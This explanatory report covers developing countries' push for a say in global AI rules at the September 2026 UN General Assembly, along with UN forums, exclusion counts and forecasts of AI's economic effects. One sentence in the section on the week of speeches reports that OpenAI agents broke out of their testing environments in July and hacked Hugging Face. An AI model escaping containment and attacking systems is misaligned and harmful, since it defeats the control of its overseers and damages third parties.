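# Developing countries' demand for a say in global AI rules at the UN General Assembly, September 2026

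## What happened at the UN in September 2026?

National leaders give speeches in New York each September at the general debate of the United Nations General Assembly. In 2026 the debate ran from 22 to 28 September, and 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned artificial intelligence (AI), up from five in 2022. Leaders from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean said that their countries should help write the rules for AI. They warned that AI, which could speed up development, could instead widen the gap between rich and poor countries if only a few wealthy states built it and made its rules.

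AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI, from national privacy laws to treaties. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, so the models it covers change as companies release better ones. Developing countries are low- and middle-income countries, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. Diplomats also call them the Global South, a label that is political as well as economic. The group includes both India, with more than 1.4 billion people, and Tuvalu, with about ten thousand, so a claim about what developing countries want may not hold for all of them.

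### The Assembly and the Security Council

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, and each has one vote. Assembly resolutions are "generally not legally binding", according to UN Geneva's *UN General Assembly elects Bangladesh’s Rahman next president* (2026). States can use a resolution to recommend a course of action, set up a UN body or conference, or approve the text of a treaty, which then binds only the countries that ratify it. They cannot use one to stop a government from training an AI model or to make a company share its computers.

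The word "generally" is needed because Assembly votes do have direct effect on the UN's internal business. The Assembly sets the organisation's budget, and a state that falls too far behind on its contributions can lose its vote. The United States paid $725 million shortly before the 2026 debate to avoid that, according to The Straits Times' *World leaders return to UN amid wars in Middle East and Ukraine* (2026), a Reuters report. The Assembly also appoints the Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, but only on the Security Council's recommendation.

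The Security Council, with 15 members, is much smaller than the General Assembly but has much stronger powers. Five members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, all member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so it can impose sanctions, which the Assembly can only urge. But any permanent member can veto a decision, and Russia's veto has kept the Council from acting to end the war in Ukraine.

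Developing countries hold a majority in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can bind almost no one. The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but no African or Latin American state has a permanent seat on it. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both hold a veto there, so the Council could not force an AI rule on either of them even if the other 14 members agreed. When leaders of developing countries use the Assembly to demand a larger say over AI, their majority therefore cannot compel the governments and companies they are addressing.

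### A week of speeches

In the general debate, one speaker for each delegation reads a prepared statement, and there is little debate. Brazil speaks first by tradition and the United States second. The statements provide a fairly complete record of what governments want others to hear them say. Delegations do not vote afterwards or negotiate a joint text. Drafting takes place between October and December, largely in the Assembly's six Main Committees, where every member state has a place. The Indian news agency IANS wrote in *World leaders to meet at UN amid wars, global crises* (2026) that "the real action" would happen elsewhere, in missions, hotels and temporary cubicles in the UN's hallways. That view is cynical, but diplomats would probably not disagree with it much.

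The Assembly's 81st session opened on 8 September. The United Nations scheduled the general debate for 22 to 26 September and 28 September, with separate meetings on climate, sea-level rise, pandemics and the right to development during the same period, which diplomats call high-level week. The 2026 theme was a broad one, "Restoring trust, managing transformation: a United Nations that delivers for all". The wars in the Middle East and Ukraine were bound to take up much of the time.

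Some of the attention to AI in September was probably alarm about safety, which rich countries can feel as easily as poor ones. Several industry leaders had just called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had broken out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by Joris de Mooij of New York University, describes these events as part of the background to the week.

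Attendance was respectable but lower than previews had suggested. Reuters had expected nearly 130 heads of state, and IANS 140 world leaders. According to *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), a UN news service report republished by allAfrica, 113 heads of state and government spoke, along with one crown prince, 11 vice-presidents, seven deputy prime ministers and 48 ministers. The other 14 of the 194 speakers held some other rank, and most were presumably ambassadors.

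More than 50 leaders stayed at home or went somewhere else, and Deutsche Welle's *¿Quiénes no asisten a la Asamblea General de la ONU 2026* (2026) went through the reasons:

- Xi Jinping, China's president, was in the United States that week but in Washington, on a state visit to President Donald Trump. AI was among the subjects on which the two disagreed. Deutsche Welle read the timing as a sign that Xi ranked great-power diplomacy above the UN.
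- Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president, cancelled his speech because his doctors had told him to rest.
- Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, had appeared on the list of speakers and then dropped out without a public explanation. His last speech to the Assembly was in 2021.
- Friedrich Merz, Germany's chancellor, stayed in Berlin after his party lost badly in three regional elections.

Nigeria's president was on holiday and sent his vice-president, and Egypt's president sent his prime minister. A country can still speak when its leader stays away, so none of these absences removed a delegation from the count. But India, Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa, four of the most influential developing countries, all had someone other than their leader make their case.

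The Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, spoke by video because the United States had refused him a visa for the second year running. The Assembly has 193 members but had 194 speakers, partly because it lets some non-members, including Palestine, take part. Not every member necessarily speaks. The United Nations record of the 2025 debate lists 189 of the 193.

### What the count of 128 can support

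Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's president, gave the figure of 128 delegations, or 66 per cent of the speakers, in his closing remarks on 28 September. He compared it with five delegations in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had used a system of that kind. If roughly 190 delegations spoke that year too, five would be under 3 per cent.

Many outlets have repeated the number, but it comes from a single count. The Center on International Cooperation took it from the UN's news service, which took it from Rahman. *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, also repeats Rahman's number. None of these sources explains how the speeches were counted. Someone may have searched the written statements for "artificial intelligence", or staff may have listened and taken notes. A speech that mentioned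 AI briefly in a list of global problems may count the same as one that discussed it for ten minutes. It is also unclear whether the same method produced the 2022 figure.

Still, the rise itself is not in much doubt. Even if a stricter count threw out half of the 128 mentions as trivial, the remaining 64 would be nearly thirteen times the earlier figure. Rahman also said that more delegations had raised AI than climate change or human rights, two fixtures of these speeches, though peace came first in his own summary. His comparison covers how many speakers raised each subject, but not how long they spent on it or how much they cared.

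Not all of the 128 delegations that mentioned AI were asking for a bigger role in writing the rules. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that on the opening day, Trump brought up AI to reject any "globalist scheme" to control it, while President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted every region to have its own computing power. Brazil's president attacked technology companies for bypassing the UN, and South Korea's worried that the benefits of AI would spread unevenly. Any natural method of counting would include all four among the 128, but only Brazil's complaint is close to what developing countries were demanding. The published accounts of Rahman's remarks do not give the number of delegations that asked for a bigger role, or the number of developing countries among the 128.

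The demand was not new in 2026. Malawi asked in 2025 for a global framework to make AI ethical, inclusive and accessible to all nations, according to *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*, Digital Watch's digest of that year's speeches. The count does show that by 2026 most governments thought they ought to mention AI.

### Rahman's closing remarks

Rahman is a long-serving diplomat from Bangladesh. The presidency of the Assembly lasts one year and rotates among five regional groups. It was the Asia-Pacific group's turn in 2026, and on 2 June member states elected him over Andreas Kakouris of Cyprus by 99 votes to 91, according to the United Nations (2026). The president chairs the Assembly's meetings but cannot commit its members to anything.

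Press reports often call Khalilur Rahman Bangladesh's foreign minister, but sources conflict on whether he kept that post while leading the Assembly. He became foreign minister in February 2026, as The Navhind Times noted when he won the Assembly election. UN News' *‘This is not 1945’* (2026) reports that he left the ministry to lead the Assembly. But *Khalilur puts dialogue, UN reform atop presidency agenda* (2026), from Bangladesh's state news agency, BSS, still called him foreign minister on the day he took office as Assembly president, and Reuters did so at the end of the month. In June, Rahman had pointed to a Bangladeshi predecessor who held both posts at once in the 1980s, according to bdnews24.com's *এত ব্যস্ত হয়েন না, অতীত উদাহরণ আছে* (2026). In either case, he closed the debate as president of the Assembly, and he had promised to be "a president for all countries". He is a different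 person from Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, whom he thanked for the nomination in his opening speech, according to a UN transcript.

His closing remarks covered the whole week. He said that only a few of the UN's development goals were on track, and that the countries with the heaviest debts and the greatest exposure to climate change have some of the least influence over the institutions that shape the world economy. He called Africa's lack of a permanent seat on the Security Council an injustice. He also discussed AI in similar terms, as a question of who makes the decisions and who has to live with them.

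Rahman asked who designs AI, who benefits from it, who bears its risks, and who is accountable when it does harm. Developing countries' complaint is roughly that a country can bear the risks of a system it had no part in designing and whose maker it cannot hold to account. Rahman also quoted a line from one of the speeches: "No machine possesses democratic legitimacy. No algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility." He concluded that the rules for AI should be inclusive, put people first and be "attentive to the needs of developing countries". He also wanted them to prevent a new divide in which a few states and firms control the technology.

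Rahman's remarks are good evidence of what he heard, or wanted to stress, after chairing six days of speeches, but they are not the Assembly's position. The members did not vote on them, and some, most obviously the United States, would not have endorsed them. The emphasis was partly Rahman's own choice. He comes from a developing country, and on the day he took office he listed "innovation with inclusion", which included AI, among his priorities.

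### Two rooms, one week

On 23 September, during the Assembly's general debate, the Security Council held its own meeting on the risks of frontier AI, chaired by France. News reports have tended to combine the two events. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story about the developing countries' demand, opens by quoting the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, who was speaking in the Council. A few lines later, it gives Rahman's figure of 128, which covers only the Assembly. The story says where the minister spoke, but a hasty reader could easily count her speech among the 128, or think that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, another American AI company, had addressed the Assembly, when they too were at the Council meeting.

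Leaders who talked about AI in the general debate chose it over other subjects, while everyone at the Council's meeting talked about AI because it was the agenda. A quotation from the general debate is therefore stronger evidence that AI is a priority for the speaker.

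## Who was writing the rules for AI before September 2026, and who was left out?

Governments began agreeing on international AI texts in 2019. For the first five years, they did most of this work in groups that had few developing countries as members. Since 2024 the UN has added forums that every state can join, but those forums cannot make rules. Whether developing countries were still being left out in 2026 therefore depends on which meetings one counts and how much taking part in them matters.

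### Clubs, summits and a treaty

The Group of Seven (G7) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also attends. In 2023, when Japan was chair, the group started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Companies can publish reports on how they follow the code, using a framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Japan also set up a "Friends Group" for other governments. About 50 joined, but the G7 had already written the texts they were supporting.

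The process may be losing importance even inside the G7. The G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from their June summit in Évian did not mention it, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing from the Brookings Institution in Washington. France, the host, invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea as partner countries, and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders. Partner countries attend at the host's invitation, so the next host may invite different ones.

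A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in South Korea, France and India. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. China, India and Brazil were among them, but the only African signatories were Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The summits have also produced the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and safety pledges from companies, but no binding rules.

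India's summit, in February 2026, was the first in a developing country, and it gave more attention to access and development than Bletchley had. The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration covers affordable access to AI, skills, energy use and scientific research. Its list of endorsers has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The declaration describes nearly every initiative as "voluntary", which probably helps explain why both the United States and China endorsed it, when the United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Hosting gave India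 a good deal of influence over the agenda, but it did less for Africa. Only 12 of the continent's 54 states are on the list, and Nigeria and South Africa are not.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, went further and adopted a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, in May 2024. Countries that join promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven non-members, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, helped negotiate it, according to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, a post on the company blog of BABL AI.

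In principle any country can join, as that post adds, but under the treaty's final clauses, a non-member of the Council that did not help draft the treaty must wait until it is in force and the Council invites that country. No African state helped draft it, so none can join yet. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, with Uruguay the only one from Latin America. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members. So far it has one, from the EU, which is not a member.

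Even once in force, the convention would bind companies differently from country to country. Each party can either apply the convention's principles to private companies or deal with those companies through "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

### The count of 118 excluded countries

The best-known figure for exclusion comes from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the UN Secretary-General convened in October 2023. For its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body picked seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many of them each country was party to. The seven were:

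- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention (2022 to 2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller intergovernmental group (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley declaration (2023)
- a ministerial declaration from the Seoul summit (2024)

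The body found that 118 of the 193 UN members were party to none of them and seven were party to all. The excluded countries included 48 of 54 in Africa, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. None were in the group of Western European and other rich states.

Some of this contrast comes from the choice of sample. Only seven countries could have been party to all seven initiatives, because one was a statement by the G7. The advisory body also left out regional agreements and the UN's own texts. In 2021, 193 states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI at UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Including it would have brought the number of countries party to none of the initiatives close to zero. The advisory body was about to recommend new UN institutions, so it had some interest in a sample that showed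 a need for them.

Still, the sample gives a fair picture of where the leading AI countries were working on AI rules at the time. It understates the exclusion in one respect, because it counts a country that only signed a finished declaration the same as one that wrote it. Nine of the 118 excluded countries ranked among the top 60 AI nations, according to the UN body's slides, which are also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*.

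The New Delhi declaration has made the number out of date, but people still quote it as current, including in a 2026 article from Fudan University in Shanghai, and nobody seems to have published a newer one. Counting Costa Rica and Guatemala, the declaration's endorsers include 12 African states, 24 from the Asia-Pacific group and 12 from Latin America and the Caribbean, so at least that many in each region now belong to at least one initiative. If the declaration were added to the sample as an eighth initiative, at most 94 countries would be party to none. The true figure would be lower, because Nigeria and South Africa had joined earlier initiatives but did not endorse this one. That is a real improvement, although endorsing a voluntary declaration is about the least demanding way to take part.

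### How the UN opened its own forums

The General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, a US-led text on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. On 1 July it adopted a second, proposed by China, on capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions to use and regulate AI. Although the two powers had put forward different priorities, each accepted the other's text, and both resolutions passed without a vote.

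In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation in which they committed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on its governance. The advisory body had recommended both, along with an exchange for technical standards, a network for capacity-building and a global fund. On funding, the leaders only asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary financing options, which led to his later proposal for a capacity-building fund.

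States then took eleven months to agree on how the two bodies would work. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks, and the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus on 26 August 2025. The advisory body had proposed a dialogue that met twice a year and let states share reports of serious AI incidents, but the resolution provides for one meeting a year, of no more than two days, and does not mention incidents. It also limits both bodies to non-military AI.

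Iraq spoke that day for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries. Its delegate said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In diplomatic language, this usually means a group has given way on things it wanted. The delegate added that nobody should mistake that flexibility for a compromise on the group's core priorities, including capacity-building and "meaningful participation in AI processes".

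### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends a list to the Assembly, which appoints the members. The list must balance expertise, geography and gender, and can include no more than two people with the same nationality or employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN employees cannot serve. The two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

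The Panel reviews existing research on AI's capabilities, potential benefits and risks. It publishes one summary report a year and can add shorter briefs. The resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond. Tanner and colleagues write that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies with their first report, saying this would politicise the evidence.

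To compare the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the earlier forums, the table shows each UN regional group's place in the count of 118, in the New Delhi declaration (including the two late endorsers) and on the Panel. The Panel's member list is from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven initiatives, 2024 | Endorsed New Delhi, 2026 | Panel members |
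|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 24 | 10 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 12 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 16 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 25 | 15 |

Africa has twice as many experts on the Panel as Latin America and the Caribbean, and they include people from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda, countries rarely mentioned in discussions of frontier AI. But the Western group, with 15 per cent of the UN's members, has 37.5 per cent of the seats. The Asia-Pacific figure also includes experts from three rich countries, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Nationality is a rough guide to whose problems an expert knows best. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Hoda Heidari of Iran, for example, have spent much of their careers at American universities.

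Such appointments often go through without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for one. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia over a possible conflict of interest. The other 72 member states, more than a third, did not record a vote. The result shows overwhelming support among those who voted and little open opposition from developing countries, but it does not show that all developing countries backed the Panel.

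The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. Neither body can regulate anything, so this is wrong about their powers. The worry makes more sense if the United States expects the talks to lead to rules later, which is roughly what many developing countries hope for. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote, and repeated the bloc's demand for "comprehensive international frameworks". China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

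### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting, open to all states, where governments compare their approaches and hear from companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the topics and write a summary. At the launch, Annalena Baerbock (2025) said in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* that the Dialogue's objective was to give every country "a voice in shaping this technology". The resolution describes it more modestly as "a platform to discuss international cooperation".

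The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, from CADE, an alliance of civil society groups, gives the same figure and counts more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 people. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not come, or who came for other events in Geneva that week. All 193 UN member states could take part, but about 30 seem to have stayed away. Tanner and colleagues nevertheless describe the Dialogue as the first AI forum in which all of them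 sat at the same table.

Before the meeting, the organisers gathered views for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most of the world's governments run developing countries, and many of them have few AI systems of their own to make safe, so this ranking doesn't necessarily mean that governments care less about safety.

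According to a United Nations transcript, one speaker from Latin America and the Caribbean pointed out that AI models often perform less safely in languages with little digital text, so tests that leave out Indigenous and Creole languages will miss dangers to the people who speak them. The speaker also wanted countries to make their rules on testing and incident reporting compatible, while letting each country phase them in as its institutions could manage. *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), from the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries run together, asked for financing and measurable progress on promises that states had already made.

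The co-chairs' summary recorded four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries build their own capacity and do not merely get access to the technology.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
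- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The first two points reflect much of the developing countries' case. But the co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, and the four points include no sums of money, deadlines or specific duties. At the Brookings discussion later that month, more than one participant called the Dialogue the first genuine opportunity for governments from the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talk in Geneva abstract and the way forward unclear.

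### A seat, a hand in the drafting, and power over the builders

A "say" in AI rules can mean being present when they are discussed, helping to draft them, or having power over those who build the technology. By September 2026, developing countries had made much more progress on some of these than on others.

Developing countries' complaint about seats was much stronger in 2024 than it is now. Any state can attend the Global Dialogue, and most did. The remaining obstacle is partly money, because the Assembly told the UN to support both bodies from existing resources and left developing countries' travel costs to voluntary donors. A small foreign ministry may also have nobody to send. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* notes that several international organisations run overlapping AI initiatives and that governments can "forum shop"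 for the one that suits them. Governments with many diplomats can do this more easily.

Developing countries have also helped draft international texts on AI, but these put almost no obligations on anyone outside the UN. Costa Rica helped lead the negotiations on resolution 79/325, the Group of 77 bargained over its terms, and India hosted the summit that produced the New Delhi declaration. No African state helped write the one binding treaty. Drafting also takes expertise, and according to the Scientific Panel's report, most countries, including many advanced economies, cannot assess frontier models or participate meaningfully in governing them. Research ICT Africa argues that African delegations should arrive with a common position based on the African Union's AI strategy, because otherwise each will negotiate alone with much stronger blocs.

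Very few countries have power over the companies that build AI models. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so those two governments have the most direct control. The EU can set conditions for firms that want to sell in its large market, but few developing countries could do the same on their own. In 2026 the US government delayed the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Many members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, then sought reassurance that they would keep their access to American models, according to participants in the Brookings discussion. The partnership includes Germany and the Netherlands as well as Panama and El Salvador. Rich countries can therefore lack this kind of power too, even when they have taken part in negotiations and helped draft the rules for years.

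## Could AI speed up development, or will it widen the gap between countries?

Developing countries want a say over AI largely because of what they think it will do to their economies. The Reuters story carried by Dunya News reported two forecasts alongside their speeches. The World Bank predicted that AI could bring "a century's worth of development within a decade", and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had estimated that it could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years.

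If both forecasts are about income, they are inconsistent. A century of growth at 2% a year makes an economy about seven times larger. Achieving that in ten years would require growth of about 22% a year, roughly twice the pace of China's fastest decade. A gain of 4% over ten years adds only about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

### The World Bank was writing about services

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August 2026, says in its foreword that AI could help extend medical, legal, educational and agricultural services to billions of people who lack them, "doing in a decade what might otherwise take a century". The Bank reasons that a country needs generations to train enough doctors, teachers and farm advisers, while software that gives a nurse some of a specialist's knowledge can spread by phone. The "century" reads as a figure of speech, and the Bank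 was not forecasting income.

The World Bank's press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), made this easy to miss. Its opening says that developing countries could "do" in a decade what might take a century, without saying what they would be doing. It adds the condition that governments act swiftly to close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions. Reuters kept the condition but replaced "do" with "development", which most readers will take to include income.

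The full report also contains much more modest growth forecasts. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises developing economies' average potential growth (the rate they can sustain) in the 2020s from 4.1% to 4.9% a year. Over ten years, that would make them about 8% larger than otherwise. In the same scenario, advanced economies' potential growth rises from 1.2% to 3.6%, which would make them about 26% larger.

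In the World Bank's best case for AI, developing economies would still grow faster than advanced ones, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so they would catch up more slowly. The Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains to wider use of AI in advanced economies, so faster adoption in developing economies could change the result.

### How the IMF paper gets to 4%

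The 4% figure comes from *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by IMF staff that represents its authors' views and is not an official IMF forecast. The paper estimates AI's effect on each sector by multiplying three numbers: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of firms or workers using it, and the saving on each task. For example, if AI could affect 20% of the work in banking, 10% of banks used it, and it cut the cost of each affected task by 30%, productivity in banking would rise by 0.6%. A low value for any one of the three numbers therefore keeps the result small.

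The authors weight each sector by its output relative to GDP and add up the results. They then assume that firms invest more as productivity rises, which nearly doubles the effect on GDP. With today's values for Sub-Saharan Africa, the answer is a gain of 0.4% over the entire decade. Getting to 4% takes several further assumptions:

| Component | Percentage points of GDP over ten years | What it assumes |
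|---|---|---|
| Current conditions | 0.2 | Few users, weak infrastructure, little effect on farming |
| Broader use | 0.3 | AI reaches other sectors that it now barely affects |
| Faster adoption | 0.8 | Use rises towards levels in richer regions |
| Farm productivity | 0.8 | AI advice raises output in agriculture |
| Extra investment | 1.9 | Capital grows in proportion to productivity |
| Total | 4.0 | |

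The extra investment is the largest item and perhaps the least certain. It follows automatically from the formula, but according to the same paper, private capital is unlikely to reach African infrastructure at scale without public support. A separate IMF analysis, which the paper cites, put the drag from knock-on effects, such as workers having to change industries, at about 0.1 percentage points a year. That could remove around a quarter of the gain.

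Schindler and colleagues acknowledge that the 4% depends on governments improving electricity, internet access and skills. Even the full 4% would be less than one ordinary year of growth, since the IMF forecast 4.3% for the region in 2026 alone (*Regional Economic Outlook*, 2026). Without those improvements, the paper's method gives Africa a productivity gain of 0.2% over ten years and Europe about 1%, so the gap would widen.

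Other forecasts are far higher. WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025) cites a report for the African Development Bank, which estimated that AI could add $1 trillion to the whole continent's economy by 2035, nearly a third of its current annual output. In 2025 the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told a meeting that the best estimates of AI's effect on productivity ran from about 0.4% to 12% a year, according to a United Nations transcript. Because that range spans a factor of thirty, it makes more sense to look at what AI needs in order to work and who has it.

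### Who has the chips, money, skills and electricity?

The AI divide, which many leaders warned about in September, is the gap between countries that can build, run and profit from AI and those that cannot. The World Bank lists 17 leading AI-related firms that were publicly traded at the end of 2025. Thirteen are based in the United States or China, and the rest are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The United States also attracts more top AI researchers than any other country.

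The contrast is sharpest in compute, the specialised chips and data centres for training and running AI models. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, less than 1% of the world's total, and most of that capacity supports telecommunications and ordinary cloud services. Nearly half of the region's data centres are in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya. Gill says in the 2025 United Nations transcript that all of Africa had fewer than 1,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, while Meta alone had more than 250,000.

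That comparison was probably rough even then and may soon be out of date. Cassava Technologies, which runs data centres in Africa, and the chipmaker Nvidia plan to install 12,000 GPUs in five African countries. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have announced a data centre in Kenya that would increase the region's capacity by about a quarter. The 12,000 GPUs would still be only about 5% of the figure Gill gave for Meta.

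Here are some other measures of the divide, from the World Bank and Schindler and colleagues:

| Measure | Poorer countries | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $2.2 billion of venture capital in Africa (2024) | $775 billion of projected capital spending by five US technology companies (2026) |
| University enrolment | 9% in Sub-Saharan Africa | 40% worldwide |
| People using the internet, 2024 | 38% in Africa | 68% worldwide |
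| Internet users who use ChatGPT, April 2025 | 0.7% in low-income countries | Nearly 25% in high-income countries |
| Firms using AI chatbots, 2026 | 20% across six developing countries | 34% in the United States |

The five American companies will spend about as much every day in 2026 as Africa received in venture capital in all of 2024. The last row looks more hopeful, but the survey covered only six countries (India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand), none of them among the world's poorest. It also covered only formal firms with at least five workers, while more than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed.

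Language is a less visible barrier. Even the largest models do far worse in African languages than in English or French, because there is much less digital text for them to learn from. Developers can partly fix this. Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the World Bank report, told The National (2026) that models trained from scratch on local languages were outperforming some other models in those languages. Lelapa AI, a South African company, has built a model for five African languages. But commercial developers may never build models for languages with few speakers who can pay.

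Electricity is probably the hardest of these gaps to close. About 670 million people have none, and 85% of them live in Sub-Saharan Africa. New connections there reach about 35 million people a year, but the population is also growing, so the number without power falls by only about 5 million. At that pace, connecting everyone would take more than a century. Supply is also unreliable, and 78% of the region's firms report regular outages, which cost them an average of 8.4% of their annual sales.

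### How AI could widen the gap

Profits from AI can flow abroad. When a bank in Ghana pays for an American model, it may become more productive, but the fee goes to a company that pays most of its staff and builds most of its data centres elsewhere. That company can spend the money on better chips and researchers, improve its model and win more customers. In Africa, by contrast, only 5% of AI specialists have reliable access to the computers they need, and some wait up to six days for results that a colleague in a G7 country gets in half an hour. Many move abroad for better access, which makes it harder to build a competitor at home.

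Schindler and colleagues warn that dominant platforms may extract large profits in this way, but do not estimate their size. Customers could easily gain more than the fee they pay, so payments abroad do not prove that AI has made a country poorer. The payments can still widen the gap between that country and the supplier's.

The second danger is to jobs in outsourced services. Call centres and back offices have let countries such as India and the Philippines sell office work to rich countries without first building much heavy industry. The Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 1.3 million people. If an American bank can answer its customers with software, it has less reason to pay for a call centre in Manila, and the Philippines loses wages, tax revenue and a way for people to enter the middle class.

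Early evidence on how AI affects outsourcing to developing countries is mixed. One large online freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. Of the other studies that the World Bank reviewed, some suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive, and others find no measurable effect. Freelance work is easier to cancel than a call-centre contract, so the platform may be a poor guide to the whole industry.

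Most workers in developing countries face less risk from AI than workers in rich countries, at least for now. The World Bank puts the share of jobs at risk of automation by generative AI at 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. Schindler and colleagues, using a different method, get a higher figure for Africa, about 13%. These figures describe what AI could do to a job's tasks, not how many jobs are lost. The risk is low mainly because so many people farm, trade or do other manual work, which also means they have less to gain from office software.

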